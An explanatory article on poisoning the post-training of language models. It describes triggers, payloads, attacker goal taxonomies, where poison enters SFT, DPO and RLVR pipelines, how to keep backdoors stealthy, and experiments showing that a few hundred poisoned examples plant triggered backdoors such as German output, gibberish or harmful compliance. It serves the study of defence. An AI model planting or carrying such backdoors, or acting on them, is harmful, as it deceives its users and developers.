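# How attackers' goals affect the poisoning of language-model post-training

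## What is post-training, and where can poison enter it?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what a machine-learning model learns. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are vulnerable to poisoning because developers train them on far more text than any team could read, much of it written by strangers. One attacker may want to plant a hidden behaviour that a single phrase switches on, while another may want to make the model worse at everything. The attacker's goal may affect how much poisoned data an attack needs, which part of training is vulnerable, whether the effect outlasts later training and whether anyone would notice. Judging these effects requires some knowledge of how developers train the models.

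To build a language model, developers first train a neural network on an enormous body of raw text. They adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) well. The result is a *base model*, which continues text rather than following instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, attributes the misinformation and toxicity of base models to their indiscriminate copying of the training data, faults included. *Post-training* is all the training that comes afterwards, usually in several stages. Developers first train the model to imitate example answers, then train it on comparisons between answers. Recent models also practise on tasks that a program can mark.

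### The vocabulary of poisoning

Suppose an attacker wants a model that replies in German to English prompts whenever a certain code word appears, and behaves normally otherwise. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) includes a behaviour of this kind among its test cases. The attacker writes examples in which English text containing the code word is followed by German, and adds them to the training data. If the attack works, the model has a *backdoor*, a behaviour learned from poison that appears only under a particular condition. The code word is the *trigger* and the switch to German is the *payload*. A trigger can also be a topic or a situation, and some attackers, such as those who want to make the model worse in general, use no trigger.

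*Clean behaviour* is what the model does when the trigger is absent. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs this behaviour to look unchanged, so Souly and colleagues measured three things. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of prompts with the trigger on which the model switches language. *Clean accuracy* is the share of prompts without the trigger on which it stays in English. *Near-trigger accuracy* is the share of prompts with a similar but different phrase on which it stays in English. A backdoor that scores high on all three is precise, and ordinary testing can easily miss it because the testers do not know the trigger.

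Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, write the success rate as a probability:

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}}\left[\pi(\mathcal{T}(x)) \in \mathcal{B}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the test set $\mathcal{D}_{\text{eval}}$, $\mathcal{T}$ inserts the trigger, $\pi$ is the finished model, and $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of outputs the attacker wants, in this case German ones. For an attack without a trigger, the test omits $\mathcal{T}$ and uses ordinary prompts.

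The amount of poison in a dataset can be stated as a *poison count*, the number of poisoned examples, or a *poison rate*, their share of the dataset. The same count can correspond to very different rates. In experiments on base models, Souly and colleagues planted 250 poisoned documents in training sets of different sizes. These documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters but 0.00016% for one with 13 billion, which was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text.

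A poison rate also depends on what the experimenter divides by. Sanderson and colleagues fine-tune on 24,500 examples but calculate the poison rate at that stage as a share of the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests. A rate of 2% therefore means 90 poisoned examples, or less than 0.4% of the whole set.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), one training example is a prompt together with an answer: say, a request to convert a recipe from cups to grams, and a good conversion. The developers adjust the model to make the example answer more probable. They do so by minimising a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly:

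$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The symbol $x$ stands for the prompt, $y$ for the example answer and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$ for the dataset. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over that dataset, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes exactly $y$ after reading $x$. The loss is zero if the model is certain to produce the example answer, and it grows as that probability falls. Minimizing the loss trains the model to imitate the example answers, whether or not they are true, safe or in the right language.

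Developers commonly compute the loss only on the answer in each training example. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open post-training recipe from Amazon that does this. Of the 44.5 billion tokens in its SFT data, 27.0 billion contribute to the loss, and the rest (instructions, user messages and tool outputs) serve only as context. For the German backdoor, the code word would be in the context and the German text in the answer. An attacker who could write prompts but not answers could therefore insert the trigger but not the payload.

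Long answers also contribute more tokens to the loss than short ones. In Rufus-Air, mathematics and coding-agent data make up 18.8% of the examples but 49.1% of the tokens in the loss, so the poison rate measured by example can differ a good deal from the rate measured by token.

These examples come from several sources. Souly and colleagues note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though they add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than that of poisoning web text. Developers also use public datasets, logs of real conversations and the output of other companies' models.

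### Preference data, with a reward model or without

Imitation needs someone to write a good answer. Preference training instead uses a judgement of which of two answers is better, which is often easier to give. Each example consists of a prompt, two answers and a mark showing the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which the fine-tuned model writes both answers and a human labeller chooses between them. *From Tokens To Agents* mentions cheaper substitutes for the labeller's choice, including upvotes on Reddit comments and the verdicts of other AI systems. An outsider could tamper with the prompt, either answer, or just the mark. To plant the German backdoor, they would only need to mark the German answer as better in pairs whose prompts contain the code word.

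The older route turns the comparisons into a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from statistics for the outcome of paired contests:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, $r$ is the score of each, and $d$ is the lead of $y_w$ over $y_l$. The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developers choose the reward model's parameters, $\phi$, to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible:

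$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

$\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference dataset, with $y_w$ the answer marked as the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The loss is lower when the reward model scores the winner above the loser. If the model already scores one answer a point higher, the loss is 0.31 when the label agrees and 1.31 when the label is flipped. The flipped label therefore pushes the scores in the opposite direction, and more strongly than the correct label would.

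Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model against those scores, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

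The first term is the average score of the model's own answers to prompts from $\mathcal{D}$. The second subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they match. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. Poisoned comparisons affect the language model only indirectly here. The reward model has to learn the preference for German, and the language model then has to generate some German answers itself before PPO can reinforce them.

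Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the objective above and show that its best possible solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever factor makes the probabilities sum to one, and nobody can feasibly compute it. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the model:

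$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ term cancels. Putting the remainder into the reward-model loss gives a loss on the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

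The ratio $\rho$ compares how likely an answer is now with how likely it was under the reference model, where training started. The loss falls as the winner's ratio rises relative to the loser's. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks against their labels, so a mislabelled pair that contradicts what the model has learned from the other pairs gains influence as training goes on. The language model trains directly on the text of a poisoned pair, with no reward model in between.

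### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right, so no one needs to express a preference. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training on such tasks. It kept the RLHF objective but replaced the learned score $r_\phi(x,y)$ with a verification function $v(x,y)$. Each training example consists of a prompt and a way to check the answer, such as a reference answer for a mathematics problem or a set of tests for a coding problem. The example contains no answer for the model to imitate, so the model writes its own.

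*Tulu 3* used PPO, which trains an additional network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate what score to expect. The usual choice now is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that saves the extra network. It samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, collects their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and gives answer $i$ an *advantage*:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

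The numerator compares an answer's reward with the average for all the model's answers to the same question, and the denominator, the standard deviation, rescales the difference by how much the rewards vary. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, within limits on the size of each step. If two answers out of eight are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, links this reliance on comparison to the large number of answers that GRPO runs usually sample. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question.

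An outsider could supply misleading prompts, wrong reference answers or faulty tests. None of these contains text for the model to copy. This makes the German backdoor harder to plant, because a checker that compares final numbers gives the same mark whether or not the answer is in German. Sanderson and colleagues call GRPO essentially robust to poisoned preference data because it uses no outside preference labels. This is true when rules set every reward and a trusted party generates every sampled answer. But *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO with a learned reward model, so the robustness doesn't come from the algorithm itself. The claim also doesn't cover poisoned reference answers or tests.

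### What a real pipeline draws on

Few developers disclose their post-training data in detail. An exception is the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data, code and intermediate model versions for its Olmo 3 family (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Olmo 3 Think, the variant that writes out its reasoning before answering, goes through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR.

| Stage of Olmo 3 Think | Size | Some of the prompt sources | Who writes the answers | What sets the target |
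|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT (32-billion-parameter model) | 2,253,916 examples | OpenThoughts3 mathematics (752,997), Aya (97,156), WildChat (76,209), OpenAssistant (6,647) | Mostly two open models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | The answer itself |
| DPO | 200,000 prompts | WildChat (40,701), UltraFeedback (32,778), FLAN (19,660) | Qwen3 32B and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B | The larger model's answer always wins |
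| RLVR | 104,869 prompts | IF-RLVR (30,186), OMEGA (15,000), AceCoder (9,767), WildChat (7,129) | The model in training | Reference answers, tests, rule checks and an AI judge |

WildChat, a collection of conversations between members of the public and chatbots, supplies data to all three stages of Olmo's post-training. But an attacker who planted a conversation there would have less control over training than the amount of WildChat data suggests. For SFT, the Olmo team kept the WildChat prompts and had DeepSeek R1 write new answers. If an attacker had planted a prompt containing a code word and a reply in German, the code word would have survived but the German reply would have been replaced. The DPO stage has no human preference labels for the attacker to flip, because the preferred answer is chosen according to which model wrote it.

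The team used other parts of the data with fewer changes. It kept complete reasoning traces from OpenThoughts3 unchanged, and took 104,548 examples with their answers from the verified part of another public dataset, SYNTHETIC-2. In the RLVR stage, it used the test cases of two outside datasets directly. General chat answers have no program to check them, so another model, Qwen3 32B, scores them between 0 and 1. The team also dropped the KL penalty from its version of GRPO, which removes the explicit tie to the starting model, and dropped the division by the standard deviation.

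Text from the live web also enters post-training data. The SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct, a sibling model that answers without written reasoning, include about 6,600 records of a GPT-5 agent answering questions with Google search and a tool for fetching pages. GPT-5 wrote the agent's own turns, but whoever controls a page that the agent fetched has put text into the record.

Ettinger and colleagues filter their SFT data for unclear licences, incomplete reasoning, errors in particular domains, mentions of other developers, excessive repetition, and Chinese characters or political values. They also remove examples that overlap with test sets. A fluent German answer would probably pass, especially in a deliberately multilingual mix. In the preference data for Olmo 3 Think, the team applied the filters for topic and for mentions of other developers only to the winning answers, reasoning that a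 bad answer can still provide a useful contrast.

Rufus-Air differs from Olmo 3 at almost every point. Its 9.01 million SFT examples all come from 17 public datasets, and Chang and colleagues rewrote none of the answers, so a poisoned answer in one of those datasets would be more likely to be trained on than one in WildChat would be in Olmo 3. Other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2, wrote much of the material, so Rufus-Air also depends on the suppliers of those models. The recipe has eight stages: SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding and instruction following, then three stages of training with tools, and finally RLHF. Chang and colleagues put rewards that are hard to game early and softer ones late, so that the model spends less time optimising a score it could exploit. They also point out that this order does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage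 changes the same parameters. It does not protect the effects of poisoning either, so poison in the SFT data has to survive seven more stages, while poison in the final preference stage has no later training to survive.

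## What can a poisoner want, and how do the goals differ?

Making a model switch to German at a code word is one of many goals an attacker might have. Long before language models existed, computer-security researchers classified attackers' goals by which property of a system an attack violates. An attack on *availability* stops people from using the system. An attack on *integrity* leaves the system running but makes it work against its owner's purposes, and an attack on *confidentiality* exposes private information. Most classifications of poisoning still start from this division, though it fits language models only loosely.

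### Availability, integrity and confidentiality

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues applied part of the division to machine learning. Their main example was an intrusion detector, a program that learns to tell hostile network traffic from ordinary traffic. An integrity attack makes the detector accept hostile traffic. An availability attack causes so many errors, in both directions, that the detector becomes useless and its administrators may switch it off. They rated an attack's specificity on a separate scale, from a single chosen input to inputs of almost any kind. In *The security of machine learning* (2010), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues discussed spam filters. An attacker can mistrain a filter to block most of a person's legitimate mail or only one particular message. Both are availability attacks because wanted mail fails to arrive, and they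 differ only in specificity.

Neither paper had a category for confidentiality. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added one, called privacy. It also described two attacks on SpamBayes, a spam filter. In the *dictionary attack*, the attacker sends spam containing a huge vocabulary, so that the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. In the *focused attack*, the spam includes words that the attacker expects to find in one particular legitimate email. Both worked when attack mail made up a small percentage of the training set. A spammer might use the dictionary attack because a user who keeps losing good mail is likely to turn the filter off, and will then see the spammer's advertisements. The attack first damages availability, but the spammer's ultimate aim is to get spam through, which is an integrity goal.

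Backdoors came later, in 2017, when researchers first demonstrated them in image classifiers. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, mostly on computer vision, fits them into the older division. It classes *indiscriminate* poisoning, which raises the error rate on ordinary inputs, as an attack on availability. It classes both *targeted* poisoning, which causes errors on particular inputs chosen in advance, and backdoor poisoning, which causes them on any input that carries the trigger, as attacks on integrity. Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack on privacy at the time.

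The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, numbered AI 100-2. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), keeps this arrangement, in which general degradation violates availability, and targeted and backdoor poisoning violate integrity. For generative models, it also lists backdoors under privacy and adds a fourth goal, *misuse enablement*, which means getting round a developer's restrictions on a model. Under misuse, its index lists only prompt injection, an attack through the text that a model reads when in use. But it also describes a poisoned phrase that works as a universal jailbreak, making the model comply with requests it would normally refuse, and this fits its definition of misuse just as well. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*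 (2026) classifies backdoors more narrowly, as violating only integrity.

There is little dispute about how to classify general degradation, but backdoors are harder to place. The term "backdoor" describes how an attacker switches a behaviour on, while availability, integrity and privacy describe the harm that follows. A backdoor can leak a private document, remove a model's refusals or fill its answers with nonsense, and these harms belong in different categories.

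### When the behaviour appears, and what it is

The word *targeted* is also confusing because it can refer to the inputs an attack affects or to the errors it causes. Cinà and colleagues call an attack *sample-specific* if it affects only certain inputs, and *error-specific* if the attacker needs one particular wrong answer rather than any wrong answer. Someone attacking a classifier can only aim for a particular wrong label or any wrong label. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that text-generating models can go wrong in many more ways, so they describe the trigger separately from the behaviour it produces. Either can be a fixed string or a concept, such as a style of writing in the prompt or an insult in the answer. The review also allows for attacks with no trigger.

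An attacker who poisons a language model thus chooses what the behaviour is and whether it appears at a secret trigger, on a chosen topic, or always. Ordinary users almost never type a secret trigger, but they raise a chosen topic on their own. The table combines the two choices, with hypothetical cases in italics. Several of the other examples come from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), which planted poison for four different goals in the raw text that models learn from before post-training. The spam filters stand in for over-refusal, a language model's rejection of harmless requests.

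| What the model does | At a secret trigger | On a chosen topic | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives useless output | Writes random characters, in an attack by Zhang and colleagues | *Gives broken answers to anyone writing in one language* | Makes more errors on all inputs after label flipping, in attacks reviewed by Cinà and colleagues |
| Refuses or blocks too much | *Refuses any request containing a code word* | Blocks one expected email, in the focused attack of Huang and colleagues | Blocks legitimate mail in general, in their dictionary attack |
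| Gives biased or false answers | Slips an insult into its output, in an attack reviewed by Fendley and colleagues | Prefers one product to its rival, in an attack by Zhang and colleagues | *Recommends one company in every answer* |
| Complies with harmful requests | Answers requests it would otherwise refuse, in an attack by Sanderson and colleagues | *Answers dangerous questions in one field only* | *Refuses nothing* |
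| Leaks text | Repeats its private instructions, in an attack by Zhang and colleagues | – | – |
| Executes a command | *Runs the attacker's command after reading a code word in a file* | *Adds a security hole to one company's software* | – |

Some combinations would rarely be worth an attacker's effort. For example, if a model recited its private instructions in every answer, its first users would notice.

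Attacks can make a model's output useless under all three conditions, but they have little else in common. In the denial-of-service backdoor that Zhang and colleagues tested, the model writes random characters when its input contains a trigger string. They suggest that a website's owner could put the string on its pages so that a chatbot that retrieves them cannot produce meaningful text from them. Such an owner wants to protect their own material and doesn't need the chatbot to fail elsewhere. In the experiment, when the trigger was absent, the poisoned models' share of gibberish was indistinguishable from that of clean models.

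In the terms of Cinà and colleagues, this attack is specific about inputs and generic about errors, because any unreadable text will do as long as it appears only where the attacker wants it. Vassilev and colleagues treat degenerate output after a trigger word as targeted poisoning, and hence as a violation of integrity. Barreno and colleagues might instead have called it a targeted attack on availability, since their 2006 scheme includes attacks that make a system unusable for just one person or service. That label is also reasonable, because the output is useless. Under either label the attack is targeted, and the attacker has the same task as with the German backdoor, which is to teach the model a new response to one signal without changing its other behavior.

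### The two extremes as optimisation problems

The contrast between general degradation and a precise backdoor is clearest in mathematical form. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the developer's clean training data and $P$ the set of poisoned examples that the attacker adds. Training on both produces a model $\pi_P$, and training on $\mathcal{D}$ alone would have produced $\pi_0$. The backdoor attacker's problem is

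$$\max_{P}\; \text{ASR}(\pi_P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |P| \le k \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(\pi_P, \pi_0) \le \tau$$

Here $k$ is the largest poison count the attacker can manage. $\Delta$ measures how much the model's clean behaviour has changed, and $\tau$ is the largest change the attacker expects to go unnoticed. The attacker wants the highest success rate possible within both limits.

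There is no standard choice of $\Delta$. Sanderson and colleagues use a reward model trained on clean data to score answers to prompts without the trigger, and check that the distribution of scores has not shifted much. Fendley and colleagues allow several clean-performance measures at once. A single measure can easily miss a decline, such as when a model stays as good at mathematics but gets worse at writing French.

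The attacker who wants general degradation has a simpler problem:

$$\max_{P}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}(\pi_P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |P| \le k$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}$ is the model's loss on ordinary test examples, with no trigger added. The limit on clean change no longer applies, because the attacker now aims to change clean behaviour. Recent surveys draw the same contrast. For example, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts label flipping that lowers overall performance with backdoors that preserve clean accuracy.

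Both problems have a second optimisation inside them, which Cinà and colleagues write out for the degrading attacker. The attacker cannot set the model's parameters directly. The developer's training does that, by minimising the training loss on whatever data it receives:

$$\pi_P \in \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\pi;\, \mathcal{D} \cup P)$$

The attacker chooses $P$ to make the test loss high, and training then adjusts the parameters to make the training loss low. Researchers call this a *bilevel* problem. Solving it takes a lot of compute, because the direct way to measure the effect of a poison set is to train a model on it. In post-training, the training step is a sequence of stages, perhaps SFT followed by DPO and RLVR, and the attacker may have access to only one of them.

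Easier methods exist, but they work less well. The attacker can flip labels at random, but Cinà and colleagues note that this may do far less damage than flipping the best possible labels, which are computationally intractable to find. According to Vassilev and colleagues, simple label flipping may need a large percentage of poisoned samples to degrade a model. Optimised poison may require knowledge of the model and its training data, which an outsider contributing to a public dataset would usually lack. The outsider can instead design the poison against their own model and hope that it also works on the developer's.

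The two objectives also differ in who can measure them. Developers routinely track performance on ordinary test examples, so they can see the result the degrading attacker wants. Vassilev and colleagues say this is why standard performance measures usually reveal availability poisoning. Similarly, Cinà and colleagues say that a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model and checks its accuracy on separate data would reject a badly degraded model but could accept one with a backdoor. A developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot calculate the backdoor attacker's success rate.

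An attacker who wants to degrade the model may still benefit even if the developer notices the damage. A fall in test scores does not show which examples were poisoned, or even that poisoning was the cause, since bad settings or carelessly collected data can have the same effect. By then, the developer has also paid for the training run. Vassilev and colleagues therefore say that detecting this kind of attack in testing may be less desirable than preventing it during training.

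Belief manipulation falls between these extremes. The attacker measures success on prompts about the chosen subject and needs the model to stay unchanged on everything else. A little arithmetic shows how visible any such attack is in an average test score. Suppose that the poisoned behaviour affects a share $q$ of the test questions and lowers the score on those questions by $d$ points. The average then falls by

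$$q \times d$$

With a secret trigger, $q$ is close to zero, so the average barely moves even if $d$ is enormous, whereas with general degradation $q$ is one and the average falls by the full $d$. An attacker who picked a common word as the trigger would come close to causing general degradation without meaning to. Vassilev and colleagues therefore say that a trigger must be rare in normal use to avoid raising suspicion.

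### Cases that fall in between

An attacker might want a chatbot to fail for speakers of one language. Anyone who writes in that language would then get worse answers, without using a secret trigger. If 2% of the test questions are in the language and accuracy on them falls from 70% to 30%, overall accuracy drops by only 0.8 percentage points. A developer who looks only at the average could easily dismiss that drop, but would see the 40-point fall if they reported results by language.

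The older schemes put this case in different categories. It resembles the targeted availability attack of Barreno and colleagues, in which the system becomes unusable for one person or service. Vassilev and colleagues would probably call it *subpopulation poisoning*, which affects every input from some group. They class that as targeted poisoning, and so as an integrity attack. In the work they describe, which was on classifiers, the attacker needed little knowledge of the model and a small number of poisoned samples, in proportion to the size of the group. The same attack may need a different amount of poison in a language model's post-training.

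Another attacker might degrade the whole model slowly, hiding the damage within the chance variation in test scores. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If two models with about this accuracy are tested on separate sets of 1,000 questions, a gap of less than about 3.5 points could plausibly be chance. Giving both models the same questions, or more of them, narrows this margin. An attacker who stays within the margin has in effect accepted the backdoor attacker's limit $\tau$, which also limits the damage to any one version of the model.

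To do more harm, the attacker has to repeat the attack. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that gradual poisoning of a system that keeps learning may be hard to detect. Huang and colleagues describe a test of this idea, which they called *Boiling Frog*, on a detector of unusual network traffic. The attacker added junk traffic to the detector's training data and increased the amount by 1% to 15% each week. Increases of 5% and 15% made the detector miss many more attacks within a few weeks. Slower increases took many weeks to reach the same result but were stealthier.

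That attacker wanted the detector to miss a later flood of traffic, which is an integrity goal. The experiment therefore shows that small doses of poison can add up, but not that general degradation would also go unnoticed. For a language model, the damage would build up only if developers trained each version on top of the last, or kept the poisoned data and kept adding to it. A developer who compared the newest model with a much older one, rather than with the one just before it, would see the whole decline at once.

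Test loss also does not measure some kinds of damage. Cinà and colleagues describe *sponge poisoning*, which makes a model take longer to make predictions without needing to make them less accurate. This attacks availability, since a slow system can be as frustrating as an inaccurate one, but the degrading attacker's objective above does not measure the delay. A comparable attack on a language model might teach it to write needlessly long answers. Developers would have to check response times and running costs to notice.

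Attackers do not fully control when the behaviour appears, either. Fendley and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added politically slanted answers to instruction-tuning data, and the model's slant extended beyond the training examples. An attacker who wanted a slant on one issue might therefore get a broader one, which would be more useful to a propagandist but would also show up in more of the developer's tests. A backdoor can also spread if the model responds to phrases that resemble the secret trigger. Souly and colleagues checked for this by measuring near-trigger accuracy, where a low value would mean that ordinary users could set off the backdoor by accident.

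## Does the goal change how much poison supervised fine-tuning needs?

Poisoned examples compete with the clean examples in the same dataset, and some goals face far more competition than others. An idealised example shows why. Imagine a learner that treats each kind of prompt separately and makes the SFT loss as small as possible. Suppose that a share $s$ of the example answers to one kind of prompt are bad and the rest are good. If the learner gives the bad answer with probability $q$, its average loss on those prompts is

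$$-s\log q - (1-s)\log(1-q)$$

This is smallest when $q = s$, so the learner reproduces the frequencies in its data. If a third of the examples give the bad answer, the learner will give it a third of the time.

Suppose an attacker adds 250 poisoned examples to 50,000 clean ones. If all 250 carry a trigger found nowhere else, every training answer to a triggered prompt is bad, so the learner always gives the bad answer when the trigger appears. If the attacker instead spreads the bad answers across ordinary prompts, they make up about 0.5% of all answers. If all 250 are on one topic that has 500 clean examples, they make up a third of the answers on that topic. The table shows what happens if the developer then collects ten times as much clean data with the same mix of topics.

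| Where the attacker puts 250 bad answers | Bad share with 50,000 clean examples | Bad share with 500,000 clean examples | Poison count that restores the first share |
|---|---|---|---|
| On prompts with a secret trigger | 100% | 100% | 250 |
| On a topic that makes up 1% of the clean data | 33% | 4.8% | 2,500 |
| On ordinary prompts of every kind | 0.5% | 0.05% | 2,500 |

The extra data doesn't affect the triggered attack, because none of it contains the trigger. It weakens the other two, so the attacker needs ten times as much poison for the same effect. A topic that the clean data never mentions, such as an invented company, works like a trigger.

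In real models, training on one kind of prompt affects the answers to other kinds. A triggered prompt is mostly ordinary text, which the clean examples teach the model to answer normally, so it takes some number of poisoned examples before the trigger outweighs the rest of the prompt. Training on bad answers about one subject can also change the answers on another. The way a model picks its words matters too. If it always gives the most likely answer, it will never give a bad answer with a probability of one third when a good answer has a probability of two thirds. The example therefore predicts which goals become harder to achieve as clean data grows, but not how many poisoned examples any of them needs.

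### How many examples a backdoor needs

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published fine-tuning experiments that varied the amount of clean data and the number of poisoned examples separately. They used two models released before 2025, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo.

In the Llama experiment, the attack aimed to make the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those that didn't. The dataset paired harmful requests containing the trigger with compliant answers, and an equal number without it with refusals. The rest of the dataset was harmless instructions. Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, randomly mixed in the poisoned examples, and trained on the whole set once. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate was about the same at every dataset size. GPT-3.5-turbo showed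 the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning service.

One of the Llama models, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused all harmful requests without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar phrase. Its accuracy on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%. The fine-tuning data in general caused this drop, since a model fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples fell to 50%. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the models losing the habit of answering multiple-choice questions with a letter.

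They also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the German backdoor, with general-knowledge and research questions in English as the clean data. At all three dataset sizes (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000), the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. However, they ran each setting only once or twice at the largest size.

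The German experiment is the better test of whether clean data dilutes the poison. Its clean examples were the same sort of question as the poisoned ones, without the trigger, so a hundred times more clean data meant a hundred times more examples of answering in English. In the compliance experiments, the number of refusals always matched the number of poisoned examples, and only the number of harmless instructions grew. An attack that taught compliance without a trigger might also have worked there despite the added data, since half of the answers to harmful requests would have been compliant at every dataset size.

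Souly and colleagues also ran an automated search for a formula linking the success rate to the dataset size $n$ and the poison count $k$. For the German backdoor it produced

$$\text{ASR} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

As $k$ grows, the exponent $0.9^k$ shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100%. To hold the success rate steady, $k$ has to grow only as fast as $\log\log n$, so going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 takes about five more poisoned ones. The formula is useful only as a guide to the shape of the relationship. It predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the measured range, and Souly and colleagues warn that many other functions behave similarly over the sizes they tested.

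The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how the model is trained. With 1,000 examples in total, the number needed to pass 80% fell from 90 to 20 as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, rose to sixteen times its lowest setting. Attacks worked best when the poison was spread evenly through the data. When all of it came at the end, 100 poisoned examples were still enough at a constant learning rate, but 20 were not. If the learning rate fell towards zero during training, as is common, poison at the end had little effect. An outsider who contributes to a public dataset would control neither the learning rate nor the order of the data.

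Souly and colleagues found a similar result on a larger scale in experiments on base models. At every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough to make the model write gibberish in response to a trigger, but 100 were not. For the two smallest models, halving or doubling the usual amount of clean text made little difference.

Every payload in these experiments (gibberish, German and harmful compliance) depended on a trigger. Triggered behaviour is the only row of the table above in which clean data has no effect, so a near-constant number of poisoned examples is roughly what we would expect from the idealised example. The results give no reason to think that 250 examples could make a model worse in general, or that the number needed for that would stay the same as datasets grow. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poison.

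### Narrow and broad goals in earlier experiments

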